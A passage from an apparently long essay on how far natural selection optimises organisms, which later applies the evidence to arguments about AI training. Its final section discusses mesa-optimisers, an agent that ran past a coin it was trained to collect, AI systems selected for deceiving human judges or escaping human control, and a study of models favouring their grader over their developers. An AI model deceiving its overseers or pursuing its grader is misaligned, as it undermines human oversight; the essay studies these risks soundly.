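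Brandon and Rausher also asked how far back in time a model should start. Suppose a population contains three variants of a trait, and the fittest disappears by chance while it is still rare. Selection then spreads the second-fittest to every member. If the model starts after the loss, selection alone explains the outcome, but if it starts earlier, chance is part of the explanation too. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants were present.

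Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, accepts this for single traits but thinks it makes the results impossible to add together. A study of how *E. coli* came to eat citrate in Richard Lenski's laboratory would cover less than two decades, while a study of how the coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, came to see the dim blue light around it would cover about 200 million years. Orzack and Sober would count each study once. Zhang sees no sensible way to weight them, because a success for selection over 200 million years means something quite different from a success over a few years.

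### No verdict so far

Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 good studies might be enough to test adaptationism, and that biologists could complete them in about ten years. They would accept adaptationism if 45 out of 50 traits proved to be locally optimal. Zhang reports that 28 years later nobody had carried out the project. According to *Optimality Explanations*, few if any biologists use optimality models for such a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, which Orzack co-wrote, gives a more hopeful view of the project and compares it to the large collaborations that sequence genomes.

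Zhang's main difficulty, which more money wouldn't remove, is that nobody can draw a fair sample of traits. Biologists have no agreed list of the traits of even one species, and they can't sample a feature that nobody has yet thought of as a trait. If they used only traits already studied, the result would depend on what had interested their colleagues. For example, people who study eyes and wings will find more good design than people who study the patterns on buried clams.

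So no test has settled whether selection is the only important cause of most traits, and no tally of successes and failures supports the general claim that evolution optimises organisms. Zhang recommends giving up the general question and asking how selection and other causes work together. Narrower generalisations can still be useful. For example, Allen's rule says that warm-blooded animals tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills in colder climates, which reduces heat loss. Biologists can use the rule's many exceptions to learn when it holds.

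Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith suggested in 2009 that the answer also depends on the range of forms being compared. Among the variants found in a single population, the most common may well be at or near a peak of fitness. But most of the body forms that might exist belong to no organism, and selection among living variants can't explain why some of them never arose. Selection may therefore explain why the length of a hare's ears is close to the best for its climate without being enough to explain why no mollusc has ever flown.

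## How much of evolution is due to drift, mutation bias and developmental constraint

Selection can act only on variants that have arisen, and only if their effect on reproduction is large enough to outweigh chance. Biologists had few measurements of how often these conditions fail when Gould and Lewontin wrote about spandrels in 1979, but they now have many, mostly from DNA.

### Mutations that spread by luck

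In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the DNA changes that become fixed, meaning that they spread to every member of a species, do so through genetic drift. According to his neutral theory, most of these changes make no noticeable difference to fitness. Selection still removes harmful mutations, and Kimura accepted that it also shaped bodies and behaviour.

Neutral mutations become fixed at the same rate at which they arise. In a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, there are 2N copies. If each copy mutates with probability u, there are 2Nu new mutations per generation. In the distant future, every copy in the population will descend from just one of today's copies. If none has an advantage, each is equally likely to be that one, so a new neutral mutation has a chance of 1/(2N) of becoming fixed. The number that become fixed per generation is therefore

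2Nu × 1/(2N) = u

A human child has about 70 new mutations, or 35 in each of its two copies of the genome. If all of them were neutral, a population of 10,000 people would produce 700,000 new mutations per generation, and 35 would eventually become fixed. A population of ten million would produce a thousand times as many, but each would be a thousandth as likely to become fixed, so the number fixed would still be 35.

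Most of the human genome seems to change in roughly this way. Where selection removes harmful mutations, DNA changes more slowly than u, so biologists compare species and look for stretches that have changed less than expected. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is under this kind of constraint. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 mammal species, put the figure at 10.7 per cent or more. Such comparisons can miss DNA that became useful only recently, or DNA whose length matters but whose sequence doesn't. Even so, most of the genome is unlikely to be a product of selection. The ENCODE project reported in 2012 that about 80 per cent of it takes part in some biochemical activity, but on the selected-effects account activity alone doesn't give DNA a function, just as the thumping sound a heart makes isn't its function.

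### The smallest difference that matters to selection

Biologists often say that selection can't "see" a very small difference in fitness, meaning that chance affects who breeds far more than the difference does. The strength of this chance effect, called drift, depends on the effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. Ne is usually much smaller than the number of animals alive.

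Suppose one copy of a new mutation changes its carrier's fitness by a small fraction s. Kimura's formula implies that its chance of becoming fixed, compared with that of a neutral mutation, is about

x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = 4Ne·s

If s is 1/(2Ne), then x is 2 and a helpful mutation is 2.3 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one. A mutation that is harmful to the same degree is 0.31 times as likely. If the effect is ten times smaller, the figures are 1.10 for the helpful mutation and 0.90 for the harmful one, so selection hardly changes the chance of fixation. If it is ten times larger, the helpful mutation is 20 times as likely as a neutral one to become fixed, and the harmful one almost never does. Selection therefore begins to matter more than drift when s is roughly 1/(2Ne), though the limit isn't sharp.

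*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists an effective population size (Ne) of 100,000 for the house mouse and 400 million for *E. coli*. The limit for the mouse is therefore about five parts in a million. Bacteria have one copy of each gene, so the limit for *E. coli* is 1/Ne, or 2.5 parts in a billion. A mutation that reduces its carrier's offspring by one in ten million has almost no chance of spreading through *E. coli*, but in mice it is 98 per cent as likely to become fixed as a neutral one.

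### Complexity that nothing selected

The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier, and uses it to explain why animals and plants have such large and elaborate genomes. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* (Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes 2022) calculates that making one useless extra letter of DNA uses about 100 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, while building a whole *E. coli* cell uses about ten billion. The extra letter therefore takes about one part in 100 million of the cell's energy, which is just enough for selection to remove it from a large population of bacteria. Animal cells are much larger, so one letter takes a smaller share of their energy, and animal populations are smaller too. Where Ne is a million, a useless insertion has to be more than 10,000 letters long before it uses enough energy for selection to act on.

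Genes can also multiply without any benefit to the organism. Suppose a gene works in both the liver and the brain, and a copying error duplicates it. One copy can then stop working in the liver, and the other in the brain, without harming the animal, because each organ still has a working copy. The animal now needs two genes to do what one did before, so selection will preserve both.

In a 2025 paper, Lynch rejects the idea that this happens because "natural selection is striving for such an endpoint". The second gene uses energy and gives harmful mutations another target, so Lynch thinks such pairs accumulate where selection is weak. Jerry Coyne's post on Why Evolution Is True, *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), quotes the paper at length and largely agrees with it. Coyne points out that selection can also favour simplicity, as in tapeworms,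 which have lost their digestive system. But he disputes Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms are more complex than their distant ancestors.

The argument about useless DNA is strong because anyone can check the energy budget. Lynch and colleagues' explanation of how fast organisms grow is weaker. They collected maximum growth rates for 934 kinds of organism. Among those with a cell nucleus that feed on others, the largest grow about 100 times more slowly, relative to their mass, than the smallest. Large organisms have small effective populations, so Lynch and colleagues suggest that these organisms have accumulated more mutations that slightly slow their growth.

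This hypothesis fits the trend, but if each mutation slowed growth only as much as it reduced fitness, a tenfold increase in body mass would require about five million mutations at the small end of the range. The smallest single-celled organisms with a nucleus have only about twice that many letters in their genomes. Lynch and colleagues therefore suppose that some mutations slow growth much more than they reduce fitness, which is possible but hard to check.

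The drift-barrier hypothesis also predicts poorly in one case where biologists can calculate the barrier. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should lower the mutation rate until the benefit of any further reduction is too small to overcome drift. The yeast study finds that the actual rate in baker's yeast is more than 3,000 times this limit. Drift alone can't explain such a high rate, and the study concludes that selection maintains it.

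### Yeast in changing surroundings

Neutral theory assumes that helpful mutations are too rare to account for much of the change in DNA. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Jianzhi Zhang's research group, dispute this in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*. They rely on experiments in which researchers made many variants of a gene and measured how well cells grew with each. In the largest dataset, which covers 21 genes, about 1 per cent of the mutations that changed a protein were helpful.

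That is enough to pose a problem for the theory. In a population of ten million animals, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming fixed, 400,000 times the chance of a neutral one. If conditions stayed the same, nearly all fixed protein changes would be helpful, and proteins would evolve much faster than they do.

Song and colleagues think conditions usually change before a helpful mutation can become fixed. A mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in the next, so selection begins to spread it and then removes it. They say in their supplementary discussion that the average effect of such a mutation over many generations is negative. On this view, the mutations that do become fixed are mostly neutral, as Kimura said, but for a different reason. In a test with yeast that evolved for 800 generations, helpful mutations made up a smaller share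 of the genetic changes in varying conditions than in constant ones.

In the reviews the journal published, one reviewer thought the manuscript treated neutral theory as "a bit of a straw man". Another noted that the measurements came from very artificial environments, and a third worried that leaving out essential genes, which a cell can't live without, had exaggerated the share of helpful mutations. Song and colleagues answered that fewer than 20 per cent of genes in yeast and *E. coli* are essential, and that stricter definitions of "helpful" gave similar results. They also toned down a claim that their findings shook the theory's foundation, and now say that the findings cast doubt on its general validity. A comment in the same journal, *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025), was favourable.

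It isn't clear that any of this applies to animals. Zhang acknowledged to SciTechDaily that the data came from single-celled organisms. Song and colleagues suggested that changing conditions might matter even more in multicellular organisms, but Olivier Tenaillon, one of the reviewers, thought they could matter less. A long-lived organism experiences many conditions in its lifetime, so a mutation's effect on its fitness is already averaged across them.

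If Song and colleagues are right, a population can adapt continually without changing in any consistent direction. Yeast that adapt this way would often fail to meet McShea's condition that a lineage's surroundings change more slowly than the lineage does.

### Which mutations turn up

The rates at which different mutations arise can influence the direction of evolution even when selection favours every change that spreads. Suppose mutation A makes a bacterium resistant to a drug and gives it a 5 per cent advantage, while mutation B gives a 10 per cent advantage but arises a tenth as often. Each B mutation is about twice as likely as an A mutation to survive its first risky generations. But A mutations are ten times as common, so A is the first to take hold in five cases out of six. The effect is weaker in a very large population, where both mutations soon arise and B can outcompete A.

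Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, looked for this effect in real cases of adaptation. Mutations that swap the DNA letters A and G, or C and T, are called transitions, and they usually arise more often than other swaps, called transversions. Only about 30 per cent of the single-letter changes that can replace one amino acid with another are transitions. The researchers collected replacements that had evolved more than once, in nature or in the laboratory, and were therefore probably adaptive. Transitions were much more common among them than expected if mutation rates had no influence.

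A fitness advantage doesn't seem to be enough to explain why transitions are so common in evolution. In 2016 Arlin Stoltzfus and Ryan Norris compared the measured effects of many mutations and found that a random transition had only a 53 per cent chance of being fitter than a random transversion.

In 2022, Alejandro Cano and colleagues estimated how strongly mutation rates influence adaptation, using thousands of adaptive changes in yeast, *E. coli* and the tuberculosis bacterium. In all three, the number of adaptive changes from each type of mutation was roughly proportional to how often that type arose. But their model predicted the details much better in some species than in others. A later review, *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution*, describes one case in which mutation rates varied 30-fold while the effect of selection varied only about twofold.

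The review also warns that biologists often label a mutation adaptive on poor evidence. If some of these mutations are neutral, they will reflect mutation rates anyway and make the effect of mutation bias on adaptation look larger than it is. Drug resistance is a safer test because its benefit is obvious. *Transition bias influences the evolution of antibiotic resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* found the same bias among resistance mutations.

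A population may also use up the helpful mutations of its most common type. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, tested this with *E. coli*, in which about 54 per cent of single-letter mutations are transitions. They made strains ranging from 97 per cent transitions to 98 per cent transversions, and helpful mutations tended to be more common in the strains with a reversed bias. So a mutation bias doesn't necessarily supply the most useful mutations.

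In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) reported that mutations in this small plant were about half as common inside genes as outside them, and rarer still in essential genes. The finding is disputed, but if it is right, mutation is biased in a way that helps the plant, because it is less common where it would do most harm. This wouldn't require foresight, because past selection could have favoured a repair system that works best on active genes. The system would have to protect many genes at once, since the benefit of protecting a single gene would be too small for selection to act on.

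Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, argued that many of the mutations Monroe and colleagues reported were errors of sequencing and analysis, and that the pattern disappeared when they used only the better data. Monroe and colleagues had also used evidence from wild populations, but Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, showed that ordinary selection against harmful mutations could produce the same pattern without lower mutation rates. In July 2023, Monroe and colleagues published a correction and a reply to Wang and colleagues, and stood by their main conclusion. The finding is too uncertain to serve as evidence that mutation anticipates what an organism needs.

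### Necks, legs and wings

A mouse and a giraffe both have seven neck vertebrae, as do nearly all mammals apart from sloths and manatees. Swans have more than 20. Frietson Galis and colleagues reported in 2006 that changes in this number are common in human embryos, but that almost everyone with such a change dies before having children. The disturbances in early development that change the number also tend to cause serious defects elsewhere in the body, and those defects probably cause the deaths, rather than the extra or missing vertebra.

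Selection therefore keeps the number of neck vertebrae at seven, but not because seven is the best number for a neck. Emily Buchholtz and colleagues have instead proposed that the number is linked to the diaphragm, whose muscle cells come from the neck region of the embryo. Both explanations combine selection with constraint, so it would be a mistake to ask what a giraffe gains from having seven neck vertebrae rather than eight.

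Centipedes are a better example of variation that hardly ever arises. Species have between 15 and 191 pairs of legs, one pair per leg-bearing segment, and the number of pairs is always odd except in rare abnormal individuals. Selection could favour more legs or fewer, but it is hard to see why 47 and 49 pairs would both be fine and 48 would not. In 2004 Ariel Chipman, Wallace Arthur and Michael Akam found that embryos of one species lay down most of their segments two at a time, which would explain why even numbers are missing. In that species, northern populations in Britain tend to have fewer segments than southern ones. Selection may be responsible, although temperature during development also affects the number. In either case, the number changes in steps of two. A defender of selection could still argue that selection maintains this way of building segments for some other reason.

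The clearest numbers come from a 2017 study by David Houle and colleagues, who measured more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. They compared how new mutations change wing shape with how wing shape has diverged between species over 40 million years. The two matched closely, with wings evolving most in the directions in which mutation varies them most.

Wings have evolved far more slowly than the supply of mutations would permit, so a shortage of variation can't have held them back. Houle and colleagues therefore rejected the simple explanation that evolution could go only where mutation allowed. Selection might instead have favoured change mostly in certain directions, and over time also shaped development so that mutations had larger effects in those directions. Daohan Jiang and Jianzhi Zhang offered a neutral explanation in 2020. If wing shape itself hardly affects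 fitness, but many mutations that alter it also do harm elsewhere in the fly, selection will remove most of them and the harmless ones will drift. That would account for both the slow pace and the match with mutation. The wing data alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Why simple forms arise more often

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, argue that symmetrical forms are common in nature partly because random mutation produces them more often. If they are right, selection need not have favoured symmetry wherever we find it, even though engineers often make things symmetrical on purpose.

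Suppose a genome has 100 positions, each of which is either 0 or 1. One shape appears whenever 10 particular positions have the right values, and a more complicated shape appears only when 20 do. About one genome in 1,000 then produces the simpler shape, and about one in a million produces the more complicated one. Symmetrical forms usually need fewer instructions, because the same ones can be reused. For example, six identical proteins can form a ring if each has the same joint, whereas an irregular cluster needs more kinds of joint. Johnston and colleagues found a bias toward simpler forms in clusters of proteins, in the folded shapes of RNA molecules and in a model of gene regulation.

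*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs* extends the argument to the branching figures that Dawkins's computer program drew from a few "genes". Simple figures arose more often there too, and could become established even when a rarer figure was fitter. According to the study, nobody has comparable data on how real bodies develop. Simple forms may also have advantages, and Johnston and colleagues don't rule out selection.

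Johnston and colleagues compare this bias with one in neural networks, where random parameter settings produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. Some researchers think this helps explain why trained networks often do well on data they have not seen.

### What a weak process can still do

Drift and biased mutation can explain a great deal of DNA, but they can't explain an eye. Suppose a protein works only if 20 positions in its gene have particular letters. If those positions drifted freely and all four letters were equally common, the chance of finding all 20 right at once would be one in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Selection can build such a combination in steps, as it did in Ayala's streptomycin experiment, if the partly correct versions are already useful. Lynch accepts this, and told The New York Times (2006) that "we wouldn't be here" if selection had not produced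 useful adaptations in organisms like us.

A defender of the literal reading can accept the evidence about drift, because a goal-directed process can be weak. McShea even requires that a lineage be free to stray. Mutation bias and constraint are a bigger problem for this reading, because they can bring separate populations to the same result even when that result isn't the fittest. If ten populations of bacteria all evolve the same resistance mutation, it may be the best one available or just the one that arises most often. McShea could count the supply of mutations as part of what steers a lineage, but then evolution as a whole would be goal-directed, rather than natural selection.

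Someone who prefers the as-if reading has to imagine a designer who ignores fitness advantages below a certain size and chooses from variants that mutation and development supply unevenly. This picture can still be useful, since it correctly leads one to expect compact genomes in bacteria but not in mammals. But the size threshold comes from 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size, so a biologist needs population genetics before the picture can help.

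Even as a metaphor, "selection optimised the human genome" is false, because most of the genome's letters did not affect how many children anybody had. Lynch writes in *Drift, Mutation, and the Origin of Cellular Features* that selection "relentlessly pushes traits to the highest possible level of refinement", but adds that drift sets the limit. Without that qualification, the claim would be misleading about mice, and much less so about *E. coli*, whose larger populations make drift weaker.

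## What the wording changes in arguments from evolution to AI training

Many people who worry about AI training start from the claim that evolution optimised humans for reproduction. The evidence on genetic drift makes this doubtful as a general claim about the human genome. Their conclusion may still be sound, so the premise is worth restating more carefully to see what still follows from it.

### The argument in three steps

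1. Evolution optimised human beings for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Human beings don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness. Many of them use contraception, for example.
3. So an AI that developers train for some objective X may not pursue X.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues made a cautious version of this argument. They call the training process a base optimiser, and they call the trained network a mesa-optimiser if it itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one used in training. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimiser and the human brain is a mesa-optimiser, and a decision not to have children may show that the two objectives differ. They thought AI systems of the time did not contain dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

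Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is titled *You Don't Get What You Train For*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote them as saying that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how it is trained. Evolution is one of their main illustrations, though they don't rely on it alone. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, describes natural selection and gradient descent as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters" to produce a required outward behaviour. Both processes are blind, but "required" is accurate only for training, because developers require certain behaviour of a network and nobody required anything of our ancestors.

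### Rewriting the first step

On the literal reading, the first step becomes the claim that our ancestors' surroundings steered them towards higher inclusive fitness. This is hard to defend in general, since selection can lower mean fitness. Even if it were true, a goal in this sense doesn't need a mind, so it gives us no reason to expect people to share it. The flasks in Richard Lenski's laboratory steered bacteria towards faster growth on glucose, though the bacteria have no wish to grow faster.

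On the as-if reading, human traits are roughly what a designer would have chosen to help our ancestors leave descendants, given the conditions they lived in and the variants that arose. Such a designer would have had little reason to give them a desire for inclusive fitness. William Hamilton did not define inclusive fitness until 1964, and an ancestor who wanted to maximise it could not have calculated it. Hunger, lust and love of children helped them leave descendants without any calculation. The second step therefore describes a good design for those conditions.

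For someone who takes the language as metaphor, the whole argument becomes causal. People have many of their desires because ancestors with those desires left more offspring, or helped relatives do so. Most people don't desire inclusive fitness, and contraception lets people satisfy some of their desires without having children. So a process that keeps whatever does well by some criterion can produce agents that don't want to satisfy that criterion.

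That conclusion follows under all three readings, but the causal version explains it best. Before reliable contraception, a desire for sex usually led to children whether or not anyone wanted them, so selection could spread that desire without also spreading a desire for descendants.

It is much harder to conclude that such a mismatch is likely. Human evolution happened once, and a single case can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that rerunning evolution from around the level of a jellyfish would almost certainly produce different results. Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so there was no desire for it that selection could favour or reject. Language models, by contrast, can learn about their own training from the text they read. The human case is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a learner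 that could want what it is being selected for.

The result is a failure only if it frustrated somebody's intention. Some critics object to the argument because evolution has no goals, and defenders reply that gradient descent has none either. The reply is correct, but it means that the intentions that matter are the developers'. A closer comparison to the developers would be an imaginary alien who put the first living cell on Earth in the hope of getting creatures devoted to reproduction. That alien would be disappointed that people use contraception. Without the alien, using contraception isn't a failure, because evolution didn't intend anything.

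### How far people have departed from the criterion

Defenders of the argument often mention sperm banks. A man could father far more children by donating sperm than by raising a family, and with very little effort, but hardly any men try to have as many children as possible this way. This is good evidence that people don't pursue fitness as such, even when they understand what it is and how to get it.

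Kaj Sotala objects to the first step, arguing that fitness measures selection and is not its target. He instead compares people with the separate desires he thinks selection favoured, including desires for sex, for children and for looking after them, and he thinks people still have all of these. A 2022 survey of adults in Michigan found that about 22 per cent neither had nor wanted children, so childlessness by choice is common but far from universal. Parents in foraging societies also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. In Sotala's view, people have always weighed children against other things they wanted.

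The size of the departure depends on whether the argument's first step names fitness or the desires that selection favoured as the criterion. People today fall far short of the highest fitness they could reach, but they still have most of those desires. From the same facts about people, someone who names fitness will expect a trained AI to depart a long way from its training, while someone who names the desires will expect it to stay fairly close.

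Sotala defends the choice of desires with an example about breeding moths. Suppose that among 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. A breeder who likes pale moths lets all the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The pale variant is fitter only because the breeder prefers pale moths, so it would be strange to say the breeder was aiming at fitness.

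The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. But defenders of the first step think fitness is closer to the target than any colour is, because the best colour for a wild moth changes when soot blackens the trees, whereas surviving and breeding always matter. Their argument resembles the one that the deer mice were selected for matching the ground and not for paleness. Matching the ground might not have mattered, but "optimised for fitness" is true of every case of selection, so it doesn't help us predict what kind of mind selection will build.

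Sotala adds that the traits selection favoured kept changing, while developers usually keep their criterion fixed, so an AI might stay closer to its criterion than people have to theirs. Training a program against copies of itself blurs this contrast, because the tactics that win keep changing even though the criterion is still to win. Sotala also accepts a weaker form of the argument, that a behaviour can persist in new conditions where it no longer has the effect that made it successful.

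### Genomes and parameters

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, grant that evolution and gradient descent both adjust parameters "according to some objective function". They object that selection can alter only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent alters every parameter of the network that will later act.

Barnett and colleagues therefore compare evolution to training a procedure that in turn trains a network. It isn't surprising that the final network's habits are hard to predict from the outer procedure's objective. They think gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, which directly changes the connections that produce behaviour. In some cases of such learning, they say, you do get what you train for. For example, someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest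 will very probably come to agree.

This objection is stronger than the one about evolution's lack of goals, because it still applies after we rewrite the first step without goals. It weakens the inference from people to networks. But the example of moneylending doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, because learning within a lifetime has mixed results too. A school that rewards high marks will produce some pupils who love the subject and some who cheat.

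Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way and draw a more pessimistic conclusion from it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes by the conversion in their supplement. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model they use as an example, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, so selection sometimes produced people who really were honest and friendly, which was simpler. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce one that sounds friendly without being friendly.

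Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that a small genome isn't enough to produce friendliness. Lions have genomes about as small as ours, and they routinely kill other lions' cubs. The supplement also attributes human friendship to the conditions in which our ancestors lived, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between people and networks comes from genome size. Barnett and colleagues think direct control over parameters makes training more predictable, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it removes a pressure that helped to make people kind. Both effects could be real, and we can't tell which is larger by comparing genomes with networks. The supplement itself recommends using biological analogies with care.

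### What a reward does

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily want reward, a warning that closely parallels Sotala's point about fitness. A reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and an agent can collect many rewards without having any concept of reward.

The update rule of REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, shows why:

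Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a)

Here θ lists the network's parameters, R is the reward for action a, and π(a) is the probability the network gave that action. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable, and α is the step size. Suppose a network with one parameter is equally likely to go left or right. It goes right, the last term is 0.5, and α is 0.1. A reward of 1 raises the parameter by 0.05, which makes the chance of going right next time about 51.2 per cent. A reward of 2 raises it by 0.10, which makes the chance about 52.5 per cent. A reward of 0 leaves the parameter unchanged and the chance at 50 per cent. The reward is a multiplier in the training program's calculation, and nothing in the rule puts a representation of it into the network.

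*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known mismatch that Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022. They had trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and when the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. One can describe this as a failure to learn the goal, or as an agent repeating what had earned it rewards. The second description makes the behaviour sound less alarming and easier to predict, but both describe an agent that often failed to collect the coin.

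This case supports the argument's conclusion without using evolution, so defenders who call evolution just one illustration of a general point can cite the case instead. Different internal rules can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards, so good results in training don't show which rule a network has learned. But Turner's point doesn't support the belief that trained agents will never want reward. An agent that thinks about reward might do well in training, and training would then strengthen that way of thinking too.

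### Whether training is selection

Selection in Lewontin's sense requires a population whose members reproduce. A single network in training is not such a population, even though the equations for gradient descent are similar to those for how average traits respond to selection. To say that training is literally selection, we have to find something that varies and that training makes more or less common.

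Soubki and colleagues use the network's possible outputs. They first tested this on a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, so that they could calculate everything exactly. The chance of a reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. They also gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated with quality. Under the same reward rule, the trait became more common when it went with high quality and less common when it went with low quality. There was therefore selection for quality, but only selection of the trait. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's experiment with silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and curled tails.

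They also tracked 15 internal features of a language model while it learned to solve arithmetic problems. The changes they calculated from the Price equation correlated at 0.98 with the changes they measured. They present the equation as an account of what happened between two stages of training, not as a forecast. The equation is exact for any population, so the close match mainly shows that they could estimate its terms well from samples.

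The *Beam Model Technical Report* does try to forecast, and its formula reveals a difference between training and the growth of bacteria. It applies to a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. If π is the share of answers that show some behaviour, and L is the logarithm of that behaviour's odds, then

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg π(1 − π)

where g is the behaviour's advantage in reward and κη is a constant for the training method. For bacteria with a constant advantage, L rises at a steady rate however rare they are. In this formula, a behaviour found in 1 per cent of answers gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. A rare behaviour seldom comes up, so training has few chances to reward it. Rare bacteria reproduce whether or not anyone samples them.

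A second approach defines selection more broadly. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) drops the requirements for a population and for reproduction. Under its definition, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts for a similar time to recent states. When the system is a population of organisms, these conditions become Lewontin's.

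Arthur illustrates the idea with a combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who tried a random combination every second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right one. If each wheel stayed in place once it was correct, even a slow version of the search would take about ten minutes. This search involves only one lock, which never reproduces. The definition also excludes some things that look like selection, such as a tube that sorts balls by size, because no new variation arises among the balls.

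Arthur includes neural networks among the examples of cumulative selection. They fit the condition about lasting states quite well. In the example with the loss (w − 3)², a step moves w by 0.6 when w is 0 but by only 0.06 when w is 2.7, so settings near the minimum change more slowly. They fit the condition about random variation less well. Training involves some randomness because each step uses a sample of the data, but a program calculates the direction of the step, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Under Arthur's definition, we can say training selects parameter settings, but this doesn't make it natural selection or provide evidence about what goals a trained network will have.

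Others apply the idea to the contents of a single network. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) argues that a better vocabulary for language models should correspond to how training changes them. Betley uses an existing model in which training strengthens or weakens the influence of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what an AI does, such as a rule for picking up rubbish when it appears in view. With this vocabulary, we don't have to decide in advance whether the network as a whole has a goal. Researchers still have to find the patterns, however, and these are harder to count than bacteria.

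### When AI systems compete

The case for literal selection is much stronger when there are many AI systems and people copy some more than others. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armed forces would favour AI systems that are selfish and hard to control. AI systems that people copy can meet Lewontin's conditions themselves, so his argument is not an analogy with the human brain.

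Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered that meeting those conditions isn't enough to produce selfishness. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that some populations are more Darwinian than others. As long as people choose which systems to copy, the process is like domesticating animals, and breeders have often favoured docility. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. The important question in this dispute is who controls reproduction, and it can be stated without saying that evolution wants anything.

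Human control also has limits if people choose badly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. That allocation is the systems' fitness. Because a program may design a successor very unlike itself, fitness may not rise and can even fall towards zero. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

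If deceiving the human judges adds to a system's fitness, the process favours both real ability and deception. For example, if the programs copied themselves unchanged, deceivers would become more common than equally able honest programs, as the fitter bacteria did. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment of their designs to what people do, so it can't show how such a process would go in practice.

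The criterion doesn't always determine which dispositions selection will produce, either. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers copied AI instances that people keep or drop because of their actions, and compares several ways of learning from the results. Suppose people reward an action 70 per cent of the time in a certain situation. A network that learns to match that frequency will take the action about 70 per cent of the time. A network trained with REINFORCE on the same rewards will take it almost every time, because that earns the most reward.

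### Evidence from training itself

Researchers can now test some of these claims directly on AI systems. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model pay more attention to its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, so the researchers had to separate the two aims.

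Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing tasks. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

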